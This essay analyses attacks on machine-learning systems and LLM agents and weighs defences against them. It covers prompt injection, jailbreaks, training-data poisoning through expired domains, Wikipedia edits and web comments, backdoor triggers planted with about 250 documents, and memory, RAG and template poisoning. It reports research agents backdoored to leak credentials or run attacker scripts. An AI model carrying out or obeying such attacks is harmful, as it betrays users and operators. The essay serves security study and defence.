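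The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate per attempt. Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates were lower because an attack that fails once will often fail again against the same model.

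Adaptive attacks also account for most of the jailbreaks that still succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks, including almost all of those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks used software that revised each attempt based on the model's previous answer.

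### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. For each batch of examples, the developer searches for the worst change within the limit and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples:

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

If the search takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. The resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and may not resist other kinds of change. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that robustness may fundamentally trade off against accuracy.

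Developers of language models can train against simulated attackers in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play to find weaknesses and then used to strengthen its models. The same attacker generated the direct injections in the GPT-5.6 tests. If OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 against it, the 0.05% rate probably understates the model's vulnerability to other attackers, whose attacks might differ from those in training.

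Formal verification proves robustness instead of testing for it. For the linear classifier, the proof takes one line. The worst change of size ε lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.05 × ε, or 50ε, so a score of 1.0 stays positive as long as ε is below 0.02. In a neural network, many units switch between two modes of calculation, and the number of combinations to check can double with every unit. Exact methods are therefore practical mainly for small networks. Faster methods calculate cautious bounds but may fail to certify a safe input. A proof also covers only the kind of change that somebody has specified mathematically, so a proof about small changes to numbers doesn't show that no email can persuade the agent to leak a medical record.

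Randomized smoothing scales better. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and lets the model's answers vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R is a straight-line distance across all the inputs together. In the linear example with σ = 0.25, about 99.4% of the noisy copies would keep the correct answer, which gives R = 0.63. The attack that moved 1,000 inputs by 0.03 covers a distance of 0.95, so it lies outside the guarantee. The defender has to run the model many times, perhaps thousands, for one guaranteed answer. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the model less accurate. The standard version doesn't carry over to text, since there is no Gaussian noise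 to add to a word.

Developers commonly train language models to follow an instruction hierarchy. They show the model conflicting instructions from different sources and reward it for putting the system prompt above the user's requests, and both above anything in a web page or an email. This training makes the claims agent less likely to follow a stranger's commands, but it can fail on unfamiliar wording. A model that learns the hierarchy too strictly will also ignore legitimate information, such as the claimant's new address. Developers also add classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker combining known techniques and found that its improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Classifiers require extra computation and block some harmless requests.

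Least privilege limits what the model can do if it is fooled. The claims agent, for example, does not need to delete records or write to addresses that the insurer doesn't have on file. Microsoft has developed a stricter method, FIDES, which tracks where information came from and, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, prevents indirect injection with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

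Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor enforcing fixed rules can stop every forbidden action and no others, provided that someone has listed those actions and the monitor sees every action before it happens. The insurer can therefore block deletions completely. It can't block email, which the agent needs to do its job, and catching a permitted email that contains the wrong customer's diagnosis requires checking its content. Least privilege makes the agent less useful, and clerks will have to approve or complete whatever it may not do.

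### NIST's proof of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, according to NIST, shows there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of the taxonomy, had set out the argument in a 2025 preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article on 14 May 2026. He told NIST that it showed there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts", but the theorem in the preprint is narrower.

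Vassilev first considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable, and there are infinitely many of these because adding harmless text to a bad prompt produces another bad prompt. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and answers yes only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement it will not confirm, whatever proof it receives.

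The argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker confirms the statement.
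4. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store n, which takes about 20 bits if n is a million.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would be a short program that outputs x, although the checker had confirmed that only long programs can. So it never stops, and the checker never confirms any of these true statements.

A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It uses the same search and adds the case where short programs can output every unacceptable prompt. In that case the statement is false, and the checker correctly fails to confirm it.

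Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the main theorem. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about how short a program can print x, but a guardrail only has to judge whether x is acceptable. A guardrail that rejects every prompt is a counterexample. No prompt gets past it, yet the theorem still applies, since there are still true statements about program length that no checker can confirm. Such a guardrail is useless, but the theorem doesn't require a guardrail to be useful.

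Another difficulty is that the search in step 3 has to recognise unacceptable prompts in order to go through them. If "unacceptable" means the prompts that the guardrail blocks, then x is blocked and has not evaded the guardrail. If it means the prompts that the guardrail should block, the argument assumes a program that can identify all of them, and that program would be a perfect guardrail.

The limit on input length weakens the conclusion further because it makes the set of possible prompts finite, and a finite set could in principle be covered by a complete list of what to allow and what to block. Vassilev rightly points out that nobody could work through all the strings that fit into a modern model's input, but this makes the list impractical rather than logically impossible.

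The proofs that do establish limits on guardrails explicitly require the guardrail to be useful. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a defence which rewrites each prompt before the model sees it can't do three things at once: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. If prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and only those below 0.5 are safe, the defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. That prompt is only barely unsafe, and Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions about how steeply danger rises to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through too. Their main theorem doesn't cover training, output filters, human review or filters that refuse some prompts.

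Amer and colleagues study guardrails, here meaning programs that filter a model's outputs. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a guardrail can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action when run is not, so any guardrail for it will make infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes may still be rare in practice, and they show that their result implies no minimum average error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guardrail exists in principle, though it may be hard to find.

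NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails continually, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on Vassilev's theorem, and the competition in which people hijacked all 13 models supports it better than Gödel's work does. Vassilev's stated aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

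Amer and colleagues give a formula for the expected loss from attacks. If a fraction α of uses are hostile, each hostile use succeeds with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If one in 10,000 emails to the insurer is hostile, 3% of those succeed, and each success costs $50,000, the insurer would lose 15 cents per email on average, or $150,000 per million emails. Halving the damage a fooled agent can do would save as much as halving the rate at which attackers fool it.

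## Poisoning at training time

An attacker who poisons training data often has to act months before training starts, without knowing what else the training set will contain, and may never have access to the finished model.

### A problem inside a problem

In evasion, the attacker looks for the best change to an input while the weights stay fixed. In poisoning, the attacker looks for the best training examples, and the weights depend on which examples the attacker picks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as two nested problems. The victim solves the inner problem by training on data that includes the poisoned examples, and the attacker solves the outer one by adjusting those examples to get the most harmful model:

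maximise over P: A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, x, y) over all examples in D and P

Here D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples and L is the loss. A is the attacker's score for the trained weights θ*, such as the model's loss on ordinary inputs. The poisoned examples affect this score only through the trained weights.

Take a classifier that assigns each number to the nearer of two class means. The training data contain 100 points with a mean of 2 and 100 points with a mean of 8, so the boundary is at 5. An attacker adds ten points at 30, all labelled as the first class. The mean of that class becomes

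(100 × 2 + 10 × 30) / 110 = 4.55

and the boundary moves to (4.55 + 8) / 2 = 6.27. An input of 6 used to fall in the second class and now falls in the first.

This attack is easy to plan because training only computes two averages. To have an input of 6 assigned to the first class, the attacker must raise the first mean above 4, which requires placing the ten points above 24. If the victim would notice any value above 10, the attacker can use 34 points at 10 instead.

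A neural network has no such formula. Slightly changing one training example can alter every later step of training, so a poisoning attacker has to retrain the network to be sure whether the change helped. An evasion attacker can get the same information by computing a single gradient.

According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the early poisoning attacks worked only on classical models whose training problem has an exact solution. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced an approximation for neural networks. The attacker trains a network for a limited number of steps, then traces the calculation backwards to see how each poisoned example affected the result. This still required too much computation for large networks.

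An attacker who can only change labels still has to choose which ones to flip. Trying every way to pick ten examples out of 200 would take about 22 quadrillion training runs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. In practice, attackers use shortcuts and test them on a substitute model, hoping the poison will transfer to the real one.

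### Availability, targeted and clean-label attacks

Availability poisoning worsens a model's overall performance. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives some training examples the wrong label. The attacker may have to flip many labels. In the two-class example, an attacker who could only relabel points at 8 as first class would have to flip 51 of the 100 to get an input of 6 classified as first class.

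The developer will usually notice a general loss of accuracy when testing the model. Cinà and colleagues doubt that attackers could seriously damage a deep network this way in practice, because the methods that worked on such networks altered a large part of the training set. They also describe sponge poisoning, a variant that makes a model slower to answer and that ordinary accuracy tests would miss.

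Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs without changing its answers on others. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several copies of the target with the wrong label. Researchers have therefore mostly studied targeted attacks under a clean-label restriction, where someone else assigns the labels honestly. The restriction applies to availability attacks too.

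Feature collision is a clean-label method that suits fine-tuning. The early layers of an image classifier convert a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between them. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to mistake one particular stop sign, z, for a speed limit sign. The attacker takes a picture x of a real speed limit sign and looks for a small change δ that solves

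minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where φ is the part of the network that computes features. To a person, the altered picture still shows a speed limit sign, so an honest annotator labels it as one. To the last layer it looks almost identical to the stop sign. When the victim retrains the last layer to classify the altered picture correctly, the boundary moves and the stop sign ends up on the wrong side of it.

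The attack depends on knowing φ, and on the victim leaving φ unchanged. If the victim retrains the whole network, the two pictures may drift apart again. Gradient alignment avoids this difficulty. The attacker works out g, the gradient of the loss that measures how far the model is from giving the target the wrong answer. The attacker then alters the poisoned pictures so that their own training gradient, h, points in the same direction. A training step on the poisoned pictures changes the weights by −ηh, where η is the learning rate, and so changes the attacker's loss by roughly

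−η × (g · h)

If g and h point the same way, this number is negative, and every such step brings the model closer to the mistake. The attacker never has to simulate a full training run. Geiping (2020) used this method in *Witches' Brew* to cause targeted errors in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet photo collection, which no earlier poisoning attack had done.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that researchers had tested nearly all of these targeted methods only on images. In language models, an attacker can often write the desired answer straight into a training example. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes tests in which ten poisoned examples taught instruction-tuned models to slip a certain kind of detail into their answers on one task. When the detail was a year, the ten examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average. When it was a name,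 the models mostly repeated the two or three names in the examples. The attack was much weaker on some tasks, with average success rates of 22% and 12% on two of them.

### How a stranger gets data into a training set

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could insert examples. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do it.

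The first is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets of web addresses, in this case addresses of captioned pictures. Each user of such a dataset downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after it was compiled, and by then some of the domains have expired. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, returned error messages instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

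The researchers then tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions. A model trained on this data misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. Attempts to make a filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia articles just before a snapshot copies them. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve whatever each article said when it was copied. The snapshot software went through articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker who edited each article just beforehand could get malicious text into 6.5% of the English snapshot. This estimate ignores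 account bans and edit rate limits, which would stop most attackers from getting near 6.5%.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain method and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

An attacker who buys domains or edits Wikipedia can reach only a small part of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections on ordinary web pages, which offer wider reach. They inserted text into Common Crawl's saved copies of pages and ran them through the filters that an open model's developers had used.

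| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters for length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

To get 250 comments into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which a program could do easily. The true number could be higher, because some sites require an account or block automated posts, and Graf and colleagues did not post on any live site. They also ruled out advertisements as a route, because Common Crawl saves pages before the advertisements load.

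### The 250-document result

Those 250 comments are a meaningful target because of an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which for a large model would mean hundreds of millions of tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

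The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

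Souly and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model that had only been pre-trained and couldn't yet follow instructions.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 200, each token is as hard to guess as one of 200 equally likely options. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

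The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

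Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This backdoor is harmful, but the attacker in the experiment controlled part of the fine-tuning data, which is harder to reach than the open web.

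The pre-training result is therefore narrower than the number 250 alone suggests. Gibberish is easy to learn, since any random tokens will do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Souly and colleagues also didn't put the models through realistic safety training afterwards. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

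Length is a problem for poisoning through comments. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged about 38 words. Some developers also use a model to paraphrase web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this paraphrasing removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they planted in ordinary prose.

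### Does the count or the proportion matter?

In the two-class example, the effect depends on the proportion of poisoned points. If the first class had 10,000 clean points instead of 100, the same ten points at 30 would move its mean only to 2.03 and the boundary to 5.01, because the clean points pull the average back. A likely reason language models behave differently is that clean text never contains the trigger, so almost nothing in it contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models learn more from each example.

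In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the fine-tuning data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's credentials when the system date reached a certain year. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. The agent never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more.

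The proportion of poisoned examples also affected how often the agent misbehaved without the trigger. In 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, it did so on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27 runs. Using too much poison can therefore reveal the backdoor. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, though, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range.

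Graf and colleagues' results bear on this question, though they weren't testing it. They trained models of several sizes on text that praised one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model then assigned the attacker's preference a higher probability. Larger models are trained on more text, so the same number of poisoned tokens can be a much smaller share of their training data. In each row below, the share for the smaller model is ten times the share for the larger one.

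| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million parameters: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters: +11.1 points |
| 560,000 | 150 million parameters: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion parameters: +11.2 points |
| 2.7 million | 65 million parameters: +18.6 points | 709 million parameters: +17.6 points |

In two rows the count predicts the shift well, even though the clean data must have included plenty about Boeing and Airbus. In the middle row, dilution seems to have helped somewhat. The count seems to be the better predictor overall, though an imperfect one.

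Many experiments can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset, because they change both together. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of attacks on reasoning models, the success rate rose from zero to over 80% as the poisoned share reached 2%. Unless the dataset shrank, the number of poisoned examples rose too.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence so far on how many documents a harmful payload needs if the developer later trains the model properly. The researchers pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents taught the models to issue a command that downloads and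 runs an attacker's script. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the attack on the largest agent worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in other text. Most of the poison's effect on the agent survived the later stages of training. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning and 92.7% at the end of training.

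When Hu and colleagues used less poison, with the rare string as the trigger, success fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Those documents were short and totaled about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Roughly the same amount of text that reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish thus produced a harmful command on about one prompt in 70, even with 32 attempts at each. Hu and colleagues ran each of the lower doses only once, so 1.4% is a rough figure.

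The stranger who fills a website with invented letters about schedule 9-K could plausibly plant a crude reaction to that phrase with a few hundred pages. Getting the insurer's agent to approve claims is more complicated, and that behavior would also have to persist through fine-tuning by both the developer and the insurer. For that, the stranger would probably need many more pages or a lot of luck.

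Larger models may be easier targets, but the evidence is mixed. In the file-path test, success rose from 13.1% for the smallest agent to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, with the same poison in the same amount of data. Graf and colleagues found the reverse after instruction tuning, when their smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in brand preference and their two largest kept less than 15%. The payloads were very different, a fixed command in the first study and a mild preference in the second, and neither team trained a model close to the size of the leading ones.

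### Defences applied to training data

Data sanitisation tries to remove the poison before training, usually by looking for examples that differ from the rest. A filter that discards outliers would catch the ten points at 30 in the two-class example, but might well miss 34 points at 10. Another method trains the model with and without each example and discards any that lower its accuracy. This is far too slow for a web crawl and misses targeted attacks, which leave overall accuracy unchanged. One of 250 poisoned documents may also have no measurable effect on its own.

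Filters for poisoned web text have to be very accurate to help. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can post 2,500. If it also wrongly rejects one clean document in 1,000, it discards about a million clean documents from a crawl of a billion. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change, so a filter that looks for imitation chat would miss it. They consider checking an agent's commands before execution more practical than filtering.

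Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and whether it has changed since. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to publish a checksum for each image, so that a downloader can reject any image that differs from the original. Checking them stops the expired-domain attack completely but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the originals. As with model files, a checksum can't reveal tampering that happened before the maintainer recorded it.

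Carlini and colleagues proposed holding back each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimated that volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Comments across the web have no comparable moderators. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. A developer who does this also loses honest discussions, some of which may be the best source on an obscure problem.

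Robust training limits the influence of poison that gets into the training data. In the two-class example, the developer could use each class's median instead of its mean. Ten poisoned points at 30 would hardly move the median. If the clean points have a standard deviation of 1, even the 34 poisoned points at 10 would shift the boundary only to about 5.2. But the classifier would be less precise when nobody is attacking, because the median of such data varies about 25% more than the mean from sample to sample. For neural networks, developers can ignore the examples with the highest loss, but those include rare and difficult cases that the model should learn.

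Differential privacy is a stricter way to limit influence. Developers normally use it to protect personal data, and it works by adding noise during training so that no single example matters much. In its simplest form, it guarantees that k poisoned examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most

e^(k × ε)

where ε is here the strength of the privacy guarantee and smaller is stronger. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can make a successful attack at most 2.7 times as likely. With 250 the limit is a factor of more than 70 billion, which guarantees nothing. A smaller ε requires more noise, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such models may be less accurate.

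Certified defences prove, for each answer, that a limited number of poisoned examples could not have changed it. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Vassilev and colleagues list, splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its group. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, an attacker who corrupts 19 of them can at worst reduce the result to 51 to 49, so adding any 19 examples cannot change the answer.

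Each of those models is weaker because it learns from only a hundredth of the data. A certificate against 250 poisoned documents would require a winning margin of more than 500 votes, so at least 501 models even if all of them agreed. A language model's developer would have to train each of these models on about 0.2% of the text and run all of them for every token.

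## Where the line between training and inference falls

A malicious email and a poisoned training set could make the insurer's agent approve the same inflated claim. The insurer would have to respond to them differently, because only the poisoned data changes the agent's model.

### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Attack at inference time | Attack at training time |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | An input to a finished model | The model's weights, usually through its training examples |
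| When the attacker must act | Before the model reads the input | Before or during training |
| What the attacker needs to know | How the model reacts, learned from its weights, its answers or a similar model | What data the developer will collect, or how to reach the weights |
| Whom it affects | People who depend on that output | Potentially everyone who uses the model or a copy of it |
| How long the effect lasts | While the model has the input in front of it | Until someone replaces the weights or changes them enough |
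| What evidence remains | The input, if somebody logged it | The poisoned examples, if the developer kept them, and altered weights that nobody can simply read |
| How to repair it | Remove the input | Remove the poison and retrain, or try to correct the weights |

An attacker who emails the claims agent may get a reply within minutes, revise the email and try again. Poisoning a web page provides no such feedback, but it can work without much knowledge of the model, because the developer's own training procedure fits the weights to the poisoned text.

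The difference in reach has exceptions. An instruction on a popular web page might hijack every agent that reads it, and a backdoor may harm nobody until its trigger appears. But taking down the web page protects all those agents at once, while removing a poisoned page after a developer has trained on it doesn't protect users of the resulting model.

The stranger who invented letters about schedule 9-K can destroy evidence by deleting the website once the crawler has visited, which leaves the developer's saved copy as the main record. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack noticed in use back to the training examples responsible for it. The developer could try this if it kept the data, but the insurer could not because it never had the data.

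Repair is harder after poisoning because training mixes the effects of different examples. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.5, and a loss whose slope is the weight minus the example's value. A poisoned example with the value 10 moves the weight to 5, and an honest example with the value 2 then moves it to 3.5. Without the poison, the honest example would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. Subtracting the poisoned step of 5 from the final weight gives −1.5 instead of 1, because the honest step depended on where the poisoned one had left the weight. A real model has billions of weights and may take many thousands of steps after the poison.

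The reliable remedy is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the model trained on the poisoned data, and train again without that data. Without a checkpoint, the developer has to start from scratch. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the same choice for machine unlearning, where the aim is to remove one person's data from a model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

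A developer can block a malicious email without retraining the model, because the email didn't change the model's weights. But the model is still as easy to fool as before, and a reworded email may work. To fix that weakness, the developer might have to retrain the model after all.

### Does the attack change the weights?

The comparison suggests that an attack is a training-time attack if and only if it is meant to work by changing the model's weights. For most attacks, this test gives the same answer as the stages that Vassilev and colleagues use. Evasion and prompt injection don't change the weights, while flipped labels and a contractor's edits do. The test depends on how the attack is meant to work because a filter may catch a poisoned document before training, in which case the weights never change but the attacker still attempted a training-time attack.

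Some cases are harder to classify because an agent's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Suppose the insurer's agent uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software adds the most relevant past decisions from a database to the model's input whenever a new claim arrives. If a claimant gets a false document into the database stating that the insurer always pays schedule 9-K claims in full, the agent may approve such claims for months, including those from people with no connection to the attacker.

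That is an inference-time attack under the test, because it leaves the weights unchanged, though it looks a lot like poisoning and people often call it that. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, lists it as "RAG poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues also treat it as an inference-time attack, putting poisoned knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection, and they cite work in which a single crafted document was enough to serve several aims. Deleting the document undoes the attack, if the insurer can find it. MITRE describes a variant in which the attacker hides a false entry inside an ordinary document, so nobody can delete the entry on its own.

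Lasting memory puts more strain on the test. Many agents save notes at the end of a session and consult them in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such agents, models this as a repeated update:

new memory = update(old memory, record of the session)

A malicious training example can influence a model through its weights, much as a malicious session can influence an agent through its memory. In both cases, something the attacker supplied once keeps affecting behaviour after the attacker has left. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that have no visible effect in the session where the agent reads the malicious text, and take effect only in a later one.

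Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways for an outsider's text to get into an agent's memory:

- the text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys;
- the agent has standing orders to save anything important, and the text looks important;
- the software summarises a long session to save space, and the summary includes the text;
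- the agent turns a task it has finished into a reusable procedure, with the attacker's step in it.

The last of these comes closest to training. Some agents revise their saved procedures after each use and assume that any step that ran without an error is sound. The attacker's step therefore stays in the procedure through each revision, and later steps may come to depend on it. The agent has learned a bad habit in the ordinary sense of "learned", even though its weights haven't changed.

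Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and on average got the intended instruction into memory about half the time. Success rates depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier attack reportedly planted its entries more than 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the attack was tested mostly under idealised conditions.

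An altered prompt template can be even more deceptive. The template is a short piece of code or text, often shipped with a model's weights, that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the single text the model reads. Some templates can contain conditions. Somebody who passes on an altered copy of the insurer's model could add a condition that inserts an instruction to approve the claim whenever a message mentions schedule 9-K. To the insurer, this would look the same as a trigger trained into the weights, but the weights would be unchanged, and a checksum covering only the weights would match the original.

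Under the test, tampering with the template is not a training-time attack, even though the attacker acted before the insurer installed the model. The closest entry in MITRE's catalogue covers changes to an agent's configuration, including its system prompt. Such a change affects every agent that shares the configuration and lasts longer than any one of them.

MITRE also records an experiment that is hard to place on either side of the line. Researchers took compiled models out of Android apps and added a small network that recognises a visual trigger, along with logic that overrides the model's answer when the trigger appears. They found 54 vulnerable apps. The researchers didn't need to alter the original weights, but the added network had its own weights. The test therefore classifies this case clearly only if "the weights" means all the weights in the finished file.

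Finally, the insurer might put five sample emails with correct decisions into the system prompt for the model to imitate. If a dishonest clerk mislabels one, the agent may copy the error. The clerk has corrupted a labelled example, as in label flipping, but the example affects the model only while it is in the input. Under the weights test, this attack therefore happens at inference time. Vassilev and colleagues use the terms differently, listing a defence against "data poisoning" for systems that classify from a handful of examples.

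### Inputs that later become training data

In all these cases, it is at least clear whether the weights have changed. But some systems are retrained on the inputs they receive in use, so one message can belong to both kinds of attack at different times. If the insurer fine-tunes its model every quarter on recent correspondence, an email that arrives as a query in March becomes a training example in April.

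Spam filters have long worked this way. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, lists adversarial inputs and data poisoning as separate types of attack, but a single email can be both if it gets past the filter and then trains it to treat such emails as legitimate. Vassilev and colleagues report several large campaigns against Gmail in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift the filter so that other malicious emails would get through later. An attacker may not need to supply much of the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. They could also target the attack to stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

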